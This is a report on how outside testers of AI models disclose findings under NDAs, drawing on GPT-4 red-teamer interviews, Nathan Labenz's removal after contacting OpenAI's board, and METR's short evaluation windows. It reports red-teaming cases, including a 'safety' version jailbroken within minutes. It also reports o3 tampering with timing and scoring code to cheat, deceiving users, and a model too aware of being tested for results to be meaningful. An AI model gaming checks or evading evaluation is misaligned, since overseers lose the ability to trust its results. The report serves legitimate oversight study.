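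AISI was therefore able to describe how a model behaved in a configuration meant for testing, and something about how the test was run. Under OpenAI's supplier terms, a private tester would have needed written approval to do the same. It's unclear from the incident whether AISI needed Anthropic's consent. An institute might also feel obliged to report an accident in its own test, even if it would keep an ordinary result confidential.

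It is unclear how much AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, may publish under their agreements with developers. The American agreements are voluntary, which gives developers some influence whatever the wording. A developer unhappy with a report could offer less access next time.

The two institutes belong to an international network with members in Asia, Africa, Europe, North America and Australia. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper logs. AISI's summary does not mention publication rights.

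Canada's institute addressed disclosure in a separate post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the site of ISED, the government department that hosts the institute. The institute thinks evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose and method of a test, identify the model's version and settings, describe the limits of the results, and declare conflicts of interest.

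It also recommends that evaluators not publish datasets with dangerous content, or details of attacks that would help people misuse a model. They should also withhold a large share of their test questions, because developers might otherwise train future models on the answers. How much to reveal depends on the audience. A developer may need the full details of a jailbreak, and a trusted government body may receive them under suitable controls. The public gets a general description.

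This list of reasons to withhold information does not include commercial secrecy or embarrassment. ISED recommends that evaluators say which snapshot they tested, even though a developer's contract may make the snapshot's very existence confidential. The post does not specifically ask evaluators to report how many days they had, though a short test would surely be among the limits of their results. These recommendations do not release anyone from an NDA.

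The table compares the main arrangements. "Not stated" means that the named source does not give the term, though a private agreement may still contain it.

| Type of tester | What is secret | Duration | Who approves publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted tester at OpenAI | Information about OpenAI's business, and results from unreleased versions | No end date in one contract; two years in the other, longer for trade secrets | OpenAI, with some exceptions | OpenAI's contract excerpts |
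| Participant in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty | Prompts, completions, findings and communications | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Participant in Anthropic's 2025 safeguard bounty | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Finder of a security hole at Anthropic | The hole's existence and details | Until Anthropic sends written confirmation | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| User of Google's AI bounty | Not stated, but Google allows public disclosure | Not stated | Not stated | Longpre and colleagues |
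| Anthropic, when it finds bugs in other people's software | Details of the bug | Usually 30 or 45 days from 2027; 90 days before | Anthropic, as the finder | Anthropic |
| Assessor working for a Frontier Model Forum member | Sensitive information met during the assessment | Not stated | Not stated | Frontier Model Forum |
| Evaluator following the Canadian institute's advice | Dangerous data, attack details and some test questions | Not stated | The evaluator, unless a contract provides otherwise | ISED |

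## What did the GPT-4 testers say in public?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to test it that same month, and launched it on 14 March 2023. Within weeks of the launch, several testers were describing their work to journalists. Murgia (2023) gave the fullest account in *OpenAI's red team*, published in the Financial Times on 14 April. She interviewed fourteen testers and named them all.

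About 50 outside experts tested the model over six months. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on it, for a total of roughly 500 to 2,000 hours. OpenAI paid most of the interviewees around $100 an hour, so someone on that rate would have earned between $1,000 and $4,000.

OpenAI had already published the names of all fourteen interviewees. The acknowledgements in the *GPT-4 System Card* list 41 testers, but the company engaged "more than 50 experts", so it left roughly ten or more unnamed without explaining why. Murgia may simply have used the list to find people to call. But only the testers on the list could confirm that they took part without revealing anything new.

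OpenAI adds in the acknowledgements that taking part is "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. This helped testers who had doubts about the launch, because nobody could fairly read their names as approval. The list also doesn't show that the testers agreed with OpenAI's account of their findings. OpenAI thanks a separate group for comments on drafts of the card, and only one person in that group, Sam Manning, is also listed as a tester.

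### Dangerous answers from early versions

According to the system card, the outside experts had access to early versions of GPT-4, including one with few safeguards, and to "precursors" of the launch version. So most of what they learned in testing was about unreleased versions, even when a fault remained in the released product.

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that GPT-4 had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He had also connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. White expected GPT-4 to help chemists work faster and more accurately, but he saw a significant risk that people would use it for dangerous chemistry.

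White warned the public in his interview without helping anyone repeat his experiment. The article doesn't name the compound or the manufacturer, and it includes none of his prompts.

Murgia wrote that the testers' findings allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear in the public version. OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, writing that it had reduced many of the risks its testers found, but that "many risks still remain" and jailbreaks could still produce harmful content. Murgia's article doesn't mention White repeating his test on the launch version, so readers could not tell how well OpenAI's changes worked for chemistry.

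Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave two interviews that leave rather different impressions. Gaulkin (2023) interviewed her for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*. Kahn said she had tested GPT-4 for about 10 hours, mostly in a "non-safety" version, and "didn't think it was that scary". She found the detailed, procedural answers a little novel but thought the threat came mainly from malicious people who already existed.

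Two weeks later, the Financial Times quoted Kahn on how the model might help with a cyberattack on military systems. She had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to". She and other security testers found the answers became considerably safer during testing.

These statements are consistent, since someone can find an answer surprisingly detailed and still doubt that it adds much to the danger. But people who read only one of the articles would have formed different ideas of Kahn's view depending on which one they read. When testers speak through journalists, both the tester and the journalist choose what the public hears.

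Paul Röttger, a researcher on online hate speech, spoke even sooner, in an interview published on the European technology site Sifted eight days after the launch (Smith, 2023, *'The risk surface is massive'*). He said he had tried to make an unreleased version of GPT-4 write things like a recruitment message for Al Qaeda, and had reported the harmful answers to OpenAI. The model refused when he later tried the same prompts, which is some evidence that OpenAI acted on his reports.

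Testers said much less about weapons. Gaulkin wrote that none of the experts he contacted disclosed details of specific tests. The system card also contains few examples on the subject. Sarah Shoker, who worked on that part of the testing at OpenAI, tweeted that the aim was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. The testers may have kept quiet for the same reason or because of a contract, and outsiders can't tell which.

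### Faults that users could check

Other testers described problems that anyone with access to GPT-4 could look for. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, "even in its later versions". She also found that the model made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English.

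OpenAI reported that, on its internal tests, the launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world. It also disclosed in a footnote that it had designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English and from a US-centric point of view. Farsi speakers therefore had good reason to wonder whether the improvement applied to them, and the comparison in Pakzad's interview gave them some evidence. The article doesn't give the size of the difference or say exactly which versions she used, but other Farsi speakers could run their own comparison after the launch.

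Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said the model gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. At one point, he said, it "acted like a white person talking to me". OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could still show bias, which suggests that the problem he described was not limited to an earlier version.

Maarten Sap, an expert on toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, was more complimentary, saying OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Sap, who is queer, had tried to get the model to persuade him to undergo conversion therapy, and it pushed back even when he pretended to be religious or from the American South. He still found gender biases that reflected social disparities, and he thought OpenAI had made some politically laden choices to counter them.

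Several interviewees worried more about what OpenAI would connect GPT-4 to. The company had recently released plug-ins, which let the chatbot use other companies' services to order or book things. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, pointed out that the model he tested could not learn or remember, and asked what would happen if it had access to the internet. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, imagined a chatbot that could post someone's private information or get into their bank account. He wanted "much more robust safety evaluations" before a chatbot got that kind of access.

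OpenAI replied that it had tested the plug-ins before launch. Gaulkin found it unclear whether any of the expert testers had used them. White had used similar add-ons, but the Financial Times doesn't establish whether they were the ones OpenAI later released. Hendrycks could criticise the new product in public because people already knew about it. But the public could not judge OpenAI's reply without knowing who had tested the plug-ins and for how long.

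Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, argued that OpenAI had to keep testing after the launch because systems behave differently in real use. She proposed a public ledger of incidents caused by language models. Sara Kingsley, a labour economist, wanted developers to advertise the risks in something like a nutrition label. Both proposals would inform the public without relying on what testers were free to say, but neither would reveal what a developer knew before releasing a model.

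### How the testing went

Many of the testers told Murgia that OpenAI had carried out a rigorous safety assessment. Their statements, Röttger's successful retests and Kahn's account of safer answers are all evidence against the idea that OpenAI rushed GPT-4 out with hardly any checks.

But testers who used the model for a few dozen hours at most saw only part of the process. They could report on their own subject and on whether OpenAI replied to them. They were less likely to know what other testers had found or which faults remained when OpenAI decided to launch.

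OpenAI's system card says the company ran its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. OpenAI had already tested several similar versions, so staff may have had little left to check, though the timing looks hurried. An outside expert who had worked on one of those versions would be well placed to say how much had changed, but none of the spring interviews covers this.

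Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, criticised the scope of the testing. In a March 2023 radio interview, Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, he said that red teaming usually protects the system under attack, whereas GPT-4 could damage public trust and institutions outside it. He proposed "violet teaming", in which people use the new technology to build defences for those institutions, as far as possible before its release. He also made his case in Wired that month.

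He also doubted that companies should make such decisions alone, and suggested asking a representative sample of the people affected. Röttger raised a similar concern about "awful but lawful" content, telling Smith that private companies decided what to allow with little oversight from auditors or governments. Both men criticised how OpenAI and its rivals make decisions, which they could do without disclosing anything confidential about GPT-4.

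Outside testers had given interviews about an OpenAI system before GPT-4 came out. In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to test its image generator DALL-E 2, and some of them spoke to Wired that year. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of the testers' main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI did so, starting with about 400 people. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers had been keen to release the system because competitors were catching up.

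The public could compare the DALL-E 2 testers' advice on the release with what OpenAI did. But in their interviews from spring 2023, the GPT-4 testers didn't say whether anyone had advised OpenAI to delay the launch or to begin with a small group of users. Such advice would have been the most direct evidence of whether OpenAI released GPT-4 against its testers' judgement.

### Did OpenAI allow the interviews?

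Murgia doesn't mention NDAs, and neither she nor the other journalists who interviewed testers that spring reported whether OpenAI had permitted the interviews. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, White would have needed its approval to describe an unreleased version, but testers may have signed different terms in 2022.

OpenAI at least seems to have tolerated the interviews. It responded to criticisms in the Financial Times article, so it knew about the article before publication. The testers' institutions also publicised what they had said. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) promoted Ovadya's interview, and *OpenAI's red team*, a notice from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Frase worked, summarised her comments. That September, Gollo appeared in Forbes' *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Red Team Hackers* (2023), which reported that, a month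 before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI had hired him to test for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims.

Some testers were more cautious. Sherwood News interviewed four OpenAI testers in autumn 2024 for *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, and two asked to remain anonymous because of their NDAs. One of the two had apparently worked on GPT-4, which was a year and a half old by then. An unnamed GPT-4 tester described the staff running the exercise as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". The testers found the process hectic, but OpenAI did not seem to be rushing it.

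These remarks are mild and reveal nothing a competitor could use. According to Sherwood News, the NDAs covered certain specifics of the vulnerabilities that testers saw, which would not obviously include how busy the staff were. Either the contracts were broader than that, or the testers did not want to risk breaching them. The public still got the information, but the testers' anonymity made it harder for readers to judge the source.

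The table lists the main statements in date order. "Either" means that the tester found the fault in testing before the launch, but users could look for the same fault in the released model.

| Date | Tester | Statement | What it concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Röttger | The model later refused prompts that had produced harmful answers | Unreleased versions and process | Smith |
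| March 2023 | Ovadya | Testing should also protect public institutions | Process | Marketplace |
| 30 March 2023 | Kahn | About 10 hours of testing, mostly without safeguards, did not alarm her | Unreleased version and process | Gaulkin |
| 14 April 2023 | White | The model helped with dangerous chemistry | Unreleased version | Murgia |
| 14 April 2023 | Kahn | Detailed cyberattack advice became safer over time | Unreleased versions | Murgia |
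| 14 April 2023 | Pakzad | Stereotypes persisted, and fabrication was worse in Farsi | Either | Murgia |
| 14 April 2023 | Gollo | The model gave prejudiced answers | Either | Murgia |
| 14 April 2023 | Sap | OpenAI had removed most overt toxicity | Either | Murgia |
| 14 April 2023 | Hendrycks | Plug-ins needed stronger safety tests | Released product and process | Murgia |
| 14 April 2023 | Frase | Testing must continue after launch | Process | Murgia |
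| September 2023 | Gollo | OpenAI hired him to look for stereotypes | Taking part and process | Forbes |
| Autumn 2024 | Unnamed | The staff running the tests were extremely busy | Process | Sherwood News |

### Who spoke and who didn't

The interviews show that people who tested GPT-4 could criticise it by name within days of the launch and describe early versions in general terms. But the interviews don't reliably show what the testers as a group believed.

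OpenAI did not choose its testers at random. It acknowledges in the system card that they tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that this probably favoured the risks academics and AI companies already had in mind.

An even larger share of the people who spoke to the Financial Times came from academia, with ten of the fourteen working or studying at a university or college. Academics are used to giving interviews, and most do not depend on a technology company for their next job. They would have had less to lose by speaking than a consultant who hoped for more work from OpenAI.

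It is hard to know which way this biases the record. People with alarming stories have a reason to call journalists, who have a reason to quote them, so the interviews might exaggerate the dangers. But a tester who wanted to accuse OpenAI of launching too early would have needed to discuss dates, unfixed faults and private conversations, which is riskier than saying a public chatbot is biased. So although Murgia found that many testers considered the assessment rigorous, some of those who stayed silent may have had serious doubts.

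Murgia quoted nine of the fourteen testers she interviewed. Of the other five, Röttger and Ovadya had already spoken elsewhere, and Nathan Labenz was the tester who went to OpenAI's board. The article doesn't report the views of the remaining two, Anna Mills, a writing teacher who examined whether GPT-4 would harm learning, and Lexin Zhou, a junior researcher in Valencia.

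## What happened to the GPT-4 tester who went to OpenAI's board?

OpenAI had already removed Nathan Labenz from the testing programme when Murgia interviewed him in spring 2023. He kept quiet about his removal until November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Four days after the firing, Labenz recorded his story for his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* is his written retelling. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, rebroadcast about an hour of the recording along with a new interview. Labenz is the only source for most of what follows, and he keeps the board member and others involved anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check his account.

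### Two months with GPT-4

Labenz founded Waymark, a company that uses AI to make video advertisements. Waymark was a paying OpenAI customer with a reputation for useful feedback, and in August 2022 OpenAI emailed him access to GPT-4, which then had only a code name, as part of a customer preview.

GPT-4 amazed Labenz. Within days he preferred it to a search engine, and he told OpenAI he preferred it to seeing a doctor. When an OpenAI employee asked him whether the model might be useful in knowledge work, he concluded that the company did not understand what it had built. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and staff directed him to the red team's Slack channel.

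He had recently handed over the job of running Waymark, which left him free to drop everything else. He says he tested GPT-4 for 80 hours a week for two months without pay.

The first version Labenz used was "helpful-only." When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. He later told Sherwood News that this version was like a car without seat belts, needlessly dangerous but not something anyone puts on the road.

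Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a "safety" version and told them to expect it to refuse requests in every unsafe category. It refused a blunt question about how to kill as many people as possible, but Labenz got past the refusal within minutes using techniques he considered basic. OpenAI staff could not reproduce the problem at first and asked whether he was using the right version. He was using the right version and had many screenshots.

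This worried him more than the first version had, because nobody had added safeguards to that one yet, while the safeguards in this one barely worked.

Labenz asked OpenAI whether GPT-4 had to meet any conditions before release, and what would happen if later, more powerful models could not be controlled. Staff assured him that they would not release the model as it was and that they had plans for its successors, but would not describe those plans. He told them he only wanted to know whether a reasonable plan existed and was not asking for trade secrets such as the model's size.

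He then told them he would have to take his concerns to someone more senior. As he remembers it, they neither encouraged him nor told him not to.

### The board member and the removal

Labenz first consulted a few friends in AI safety research. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do, so he gave them one. He said GPT-4 seemed safe enough to release, but its successor might not be unless OpenAI got better at controlling its models. They advised him to speak to the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI, and put him in touch with a board member.

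The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz, a customer from a small video company, had been using it for two months. He urged the board member to try it and to find out why the model's abilities were improving so much faster than its safeguards. The board member thanked him and promised to look into it.

Soon afterwards, the staff running the red team called Labenz to an online meeting. They said they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and they ended his participation. Another tester he had consulted had told them. Labenz believes this tester feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more of them. The board member then wrote that they had learned of his "indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally.

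Labenz's account doesn't establish that OpenAI punished him for going to the board, though the timing fits. OpenAI told him he was removed because he had talked to outsiders, and he had described an unreleased model to several. OpenAI could have removed him for that even if he had never met a board member.

His account is also limited by his memory. He told the story a year later and said that repetition might have slightly corrupted his recollection of the board member's words.

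### His criticisms of the programme

Labenz thought the red team was a poor effort for such an important model. He counted about 30 participants, half of them engaged, and for a while he wrote about half the messages in the channel. Most of the others had little skill at writing prompts, and OpenAI gave them little direction, coaching or feedback. One tester reported that the model was no better than the much weaker GPT-3, and Labenz was certain that the prompts were to blame. A tester who underestimates a model's abilities will probably also underestimate the harm it can do.

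OpenAI also told the testers not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. Labenz found this odd and tried individual benchmark questions by hand.

Labenz's count of 30 testers is well short of the 50 that Murgia reported, but it could be right for the part of the exercise he saw. He left after about two months of a six-month exercise, and OpenAI may have recruited more testers later or worked with some outside the Slack channel.

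He also judged the other testers by an unusual standard. Eighty hours a week for two months comes to about 700 hours, while the testers described in the Financial Times typically worked 10 to 40. A chemist who did 20 careful hours of work would have seemed to be doing little by comparison. His complaint that OpenAI gave little guidance doesn't depend on this comparison, and it is more serious, because people with only 20 hours have little time to learn to use a new model by themselves.

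### Had he signed an NDA?

Labenz has not made clear whether he signed an NDA. He writes in his essay that leading developers tend to keep red teamers' findings "under NDA", but he doesn't say whether he was under one, and he doesn't mention an NDA in the story that 80,000 Hours broadcast. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI usually asked red teamers to sign one, yet Labenz spoke to the outlet under his own name, unlike the two testers who cited their NDAs. He may have had no NDA, or a narrower one, or he may have been less worried about it.

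The way he joined the red team weakly suggests that he signed no new nondisclosure agreement. He already had access to GPT-4 as a customer, staff told him he could just start taking part in the Slack channel, and he doesn't mention any new paperwork. But Waymark's customer contract or the preview terms may well have had a confidentiality clause, and people telling a dramatic story tend to leave out such details.

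He also doesn't say that OpenAI cited a contract when it removed him. He says staff told him that his conversations were not appropriate, which an organiser might say whether or not there was an NDA.

Before the launch, Labenz told his friends how powerful GPT-4 was and how poorly OpenAI controlled it, and he took the same concerns to the board member. He may also have discussed the model in public. His essay links to posts from January 2023, two months before the launch, next to its passages on the purely helpful model and the failed safety version. He doesn't say there whether those posts revealed that he was describing an unreleased OpenAI model.

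After the launch he spoke freely about the model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *GPT4*, recorded about a day later, he said that the version he tested would answer questions about mass killing, and that OpenAI had told red teamers almost nothing about how it trained the model. He went further two weeks after the launch in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, describing the assassination advice and complaining that OpenAI had kept testers uninformed about its safety plans. He discussed his testing again that May in the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4* (2023).

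Labenz was therefore describing an unreleased version of GPT-4, and some of the testing process, almost as soon as the model came out. He doesn't say whether he asked for OpenAI's approval or whether the company objected.

But he left out the board member and his own removal from the programme, and in the March episode said only that the programme eventually "wound down". OpenAI had thanked him by name in the GPT-4 system card along with the other testers, so anyone who compared the two would have assumed he stayed until the end.

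### Why he waited

Labenz had several reasons for keeping quiet, and they don't all apply to the same information.

He was worried about his company's relationship with OpenAI. Waymark built its product on OpenAI's models, and his colleagues were proud that OpenAI featured the company on its website. He told listeners that he had already experienced "a little bit of tit for tat" from OpenAI and didn't want more. He doesn't report that OpenAI ever threatened Waymark, but after losing one kind of access, he could easily imagine losing another.

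He also didn't want to advertise ways of committing crimes, mainly spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors fraudulent messages to a particular victim. During the red teaming, he had submitted a prompt that openly asked GPT-4 to trick someone into giving up personal information, and the model complied. It still complied after the launch. Labenz says he tried the prompt on each new version and reported the results to OpenAI, which thanked him for the feedback. Only GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, refused the original prompt, but it still complied with a subtler one.

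Any user could have discovered that GPT-4 would help a fraudster, but only someone with inside knowledge could reveal that OpenAI had known this before the launch. Labenz had mentioned on his podcast that a fault found during the red teaming remained unfixed, without saying what it was. By November 2023 he saw less reason for secrecy, because criminals could get the same help from freely available models with no safeguards.

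Publishing Labenz's story about going to the board would not have helped criminals, but he held it back, partly because he thought it would look like an attack on OpenAI however carefully he told it. After Altman's firing became world news, Labenz thought the story could help people understand the board without becoming the focus of attention.

He suggested that the board might have lost confidence in Altman after several communication failures like the one he had seen, but he did not claim to have caused the firing. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, cautioned that nearly everyone involved in the dispute denied that it was about a specific disagreement over safety.

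Labenz had considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress soon after his removal. He decided to wait, since he could tell the story later, and in the following weeks he became less alarmed.

### His later view of OpenAI

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. Labenz immediately tried his old red-team prompts on it. People found many ways round its safeguards that day, but he thought the safeguards worked far better than the ones he had tested. He guessed that OpenAI was trying them out on a weaker model before releasing GPT-4, and he emailed the company to say how pleased he was.

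Over the next year Labenz came to view OpenAI even more favourably. The company had held GPT-4 back for about six months after training it. He had not known at the time that Microsoft researchers were also studying the model. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and joined other developers in making commitments to the White House that included independent testing. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that in 2022 he had feared OpenAI's efforts were negligent, but that he now thought they were serious, though possibly still inadequate.

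The tester did not withdraw his criticisms. He wrote that OpenAI "never really did get GPT-4 under control", and he questioned its determination to build AI that outperforms people at most work. He was still a customer and had friends at the company, so readers might discount his praise a little.

Labenz told OpenAI at the end of his testing that he supported launching GPT-4, because he expected the good to far outweigh the bad. He warned that the next generation might be too dangerous to release if safeguards did not improve. If he had told the board story in March 2023, the public would have learned that a director responsible for overseeing OpenAI had not tried its most powerful model, but this would not have been evidence that the released model was unsafe, because OpenAI had kept working on it for months after he left.

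His change of mind also suggests that OpenAI could have avoided much of the trouble by telling him more. He says he probably would not have worked nearly as hard if he had known about the Microsoft research. He might not have looked for a board member either.

None of Labenz's accounts includes a public response from OpenAI. He says that when he later criticised its policy of telling red teamers so little, staff privately acknowledged that they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently. Sherwood News asked OpenAI for comment for a 2024 article about red teaming and got no reply. It is therefore unclear what the "indiscretions" were, and whether OpenAI would describe them as Labenz does.

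### Loss of access as a sanction

Labenz's case shows little about the effects of NDAs because it is unclear whether he was under one. It is better evidence that a developer can punish a tester without using an NDA.

To sue him, OpenAI would have needed a contract and proof that he broke it. A lawsuit would also have drawn attention to a model that OpenAI had not announced. Removing him took one online meeting, and he could not appeal. The removal also seems to have damaged his credibility, since the board member heard OpenAI's side and stopped discussing the matter with him.

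Removal also limits what a tester can find out. Labenz lost the chance to test later versions, so he could not check before the launch whether OpenAI had repaired the safeguards that failed in October.

The punishment hurts some testers more than others. Labenz was unpaid and had his own company, but an organisation that exists to test unreleased models would lose much of its work, and perhaps its funding. The threat can also outlast an NDA and extend to things the NDA doesn't cover. A tester whose confidentiality period has ended may still hesitate to criticise a public product if she hopes to test the next one.

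In principle, a developer can no longer keep a tester quiet by threatening removal once it has removed them. Labenz had no place on the red team to protect after autumn 2022, but he still kept his removal secret for about a year. His business relationship with OpenAI seems to have kept him quiet, as an NDA might otherwise have done.

This is a single case from an early programme, and it can't show how often developers remove testers or how many testers stay quiet to avoid being removed. Later testers who heard the story might have concluded that OpenAI removes people who talk, or they might have noticed that Labenz eventually told nearly everything under his own name and doesn't report being punished for his public interviews about GPT-4.

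### What Labenz proposed

Labenz's boldest proposal is to require developers to let the public red-team models continuously during training. The requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the level at which a White House order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government. Developers could keep their training methods secret. Labenz argues that people have a right to know what the most advanced systems can do, and that no small group can discover it all.

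This would make NDAs on a model's behaviour largely pointless. Anyone could record how an early version answered a question and compare it with the version on sale, and the dates would show how much time the developer had to fix problems.

Testing early versions in public can be dangerous. If the first version of GPT-4 that Labenz used had been tested this way, anyone could have used it to get advice on mass killing. He opposes unrestricted release of the most powerful models, but he doesn't explain how public red teaming would avoid the same danger. A developer could open only versions with working safeguards, but the public would then learn less about what the underlying model can do. Competitors could also take part and get an early look at the product.

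A more modest idea is for developers to tell testers more. Labenz warned OpenAI that showing people a frightening model while refusing to discuss the company's safety plans was bad for their mental health and might radicalise some of them. A developer could describe its conditions for launch without revealing how it trained the model, and testers who knew those conditions could judge whether the developer had met them. Labenz told Sherwood News that he expected red teaming to eventually move to a truly independent organisation, probably for good reason.

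Finally, he wants protection for testers who report concerns. He hopes red-teaming organisations will negotiate it in their agreements with developers, and that the government will establish that developers can't cut testers off for speaking up. He also suggests whistleblower protections specific to AI, depending on what the law already covers.

A ban on cutting testers off would address what happened to the GPT-4 tester more directly than a shorter NDA would. But it would be hard to enforce, because a developer could let a project end and not invite a tester to the next one. The tester would then have to prove why they weren't invited.

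Such a rule would also have to specify whom a tester may talk to. Labenz's meeting with the board member is an easy case, since overseeing OpenAI was the board's job. His earlier conversations with friends are a harder case, and they may be what OpenAI objected to. But he went to the board because those friends advised it, and one of his contacts made the introduction. A rule that protected only the final report would leave a tester unprotected while she was deciding where to send it.

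## How have complaints about hurried or poor testing reached the public?

Nathan Labenz made his complaint public under his own name, but a year late and after OpenAI had removed him from its programme. Evaluation organisations have mentioned short deadlines in their published reports, employees and testers have talked to journalists anonymously, and one group of testers openly broke OpenAI's rules.

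### Remarks in published evaluations

METR's comments on its own tests are easy to miss because they sound like ordinary scientific caution. In 2024 it evaluated o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. The models did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had evaluated. But METR added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", because it didn't know how much better they might do with better tools or more attempts. When METR tested the full o1, it used an earlier checkpoint than the version OpenAI released.

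METR was more direct about o3, which OpenAI launched in April 2025. It wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected a more thorough effort to produce higher scores. TechCrunch put the short testing time in its headline, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

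In its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI reported that METR's testing lasted 15 days, without specifying whether these were working days. OpenAI also summarised METR's report but left out the remark about the short time, so someone who read only the system card would not have learned that METR thought 15 days was too little to get the model's best performance.

OpenAI didn't say how long the other outside assessors of o3 spent testing it. These included Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes. In its summary of Apollo's findings, OpenAI reported that o3 sometimes deceived users but didn't mention testing time.

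METR's results for o3 help explain why evaluators want more time. METR caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work so that a slow program looked fast. If the model had a 1% chance of cheating on every attempt, an evaluator who ran 100 attempts would have a 37% chance of seeing no cheating. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 300 attempts.

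The rate varied between tasks. On one programming task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. At that rate, ten runs would expose the cheating about nine times in ten, but only if the evaluator had thought to include that task. An evaluator with two weeks may not have time to add new tasks.

METR's testing of o3 was limited by its access to the model as well as by time. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs to suggest that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but it acknowledged that the outputs might not reveal this. A reliable check would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

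METR's time with OpenAI's models grew and then shrank during 2025. METR got GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February and GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August. Four weeks roughly meets the EU code of practice's standard of 20 business days. The evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November took about two weeks.

METR did that last evaluation under what it called a "standard NDA", and it probably had a similar agreement for o3. If so, the agreement didn't prevent METR from saying its testing time was short. The length of testing is process information, which OpenAI's published contract terms would let the company withhold, but OpenAI itself published the exact number of days. METR's remark was also polite. It described the limits of METR's own results and did not accuse OpenAI of launching too soon.

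Developers have also admitted weaknesses in their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic wrote that the model had roughly reached the test scores the company had previously used to rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research. The company had to rely on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees instead. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available then or soon, but some thought it could with powerful enough tools.

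This admission is striking because Anthropic called the same safety evaluation its most comprehensive so far. Even a thorough test can fail to settle the question. Apollo Research had a different problem with the same model, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on LessWrong. Apollo could not get meaningful results because the model was too aware that it was being tested. The essay criticizes Anthropic for treating this as a procedural footnote. But Anthropic had disclosed the problem, so the critic did not need a leak to complain about how little prominence it received.

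### The week of tests on GPT-4o

In a July 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The tests were the first big trial of OpenAI's "preparedness" protocol, which is meant to catch catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Testers squeezed them into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

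OpenAI invited staff to a party for the new product before testing began, and one source complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

The three sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The Post didn't give their jobs or specify their contracts, and it identified none of them as an external tester. One said "we basically failed at the process", which suggests that this source was an employee. In June, several current and former OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public about risks.

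Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, speaking for the team, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He considered that sufficient but said the timing had been "squeezed", and that afterwards the team said, "Let's not do it again." The Post granted him anonymity too, so that he could discuss sensitive company information.

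The representative also said that the team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said the team warned the advisory group that reviews the results that there would be little time to analyse them. In April, he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

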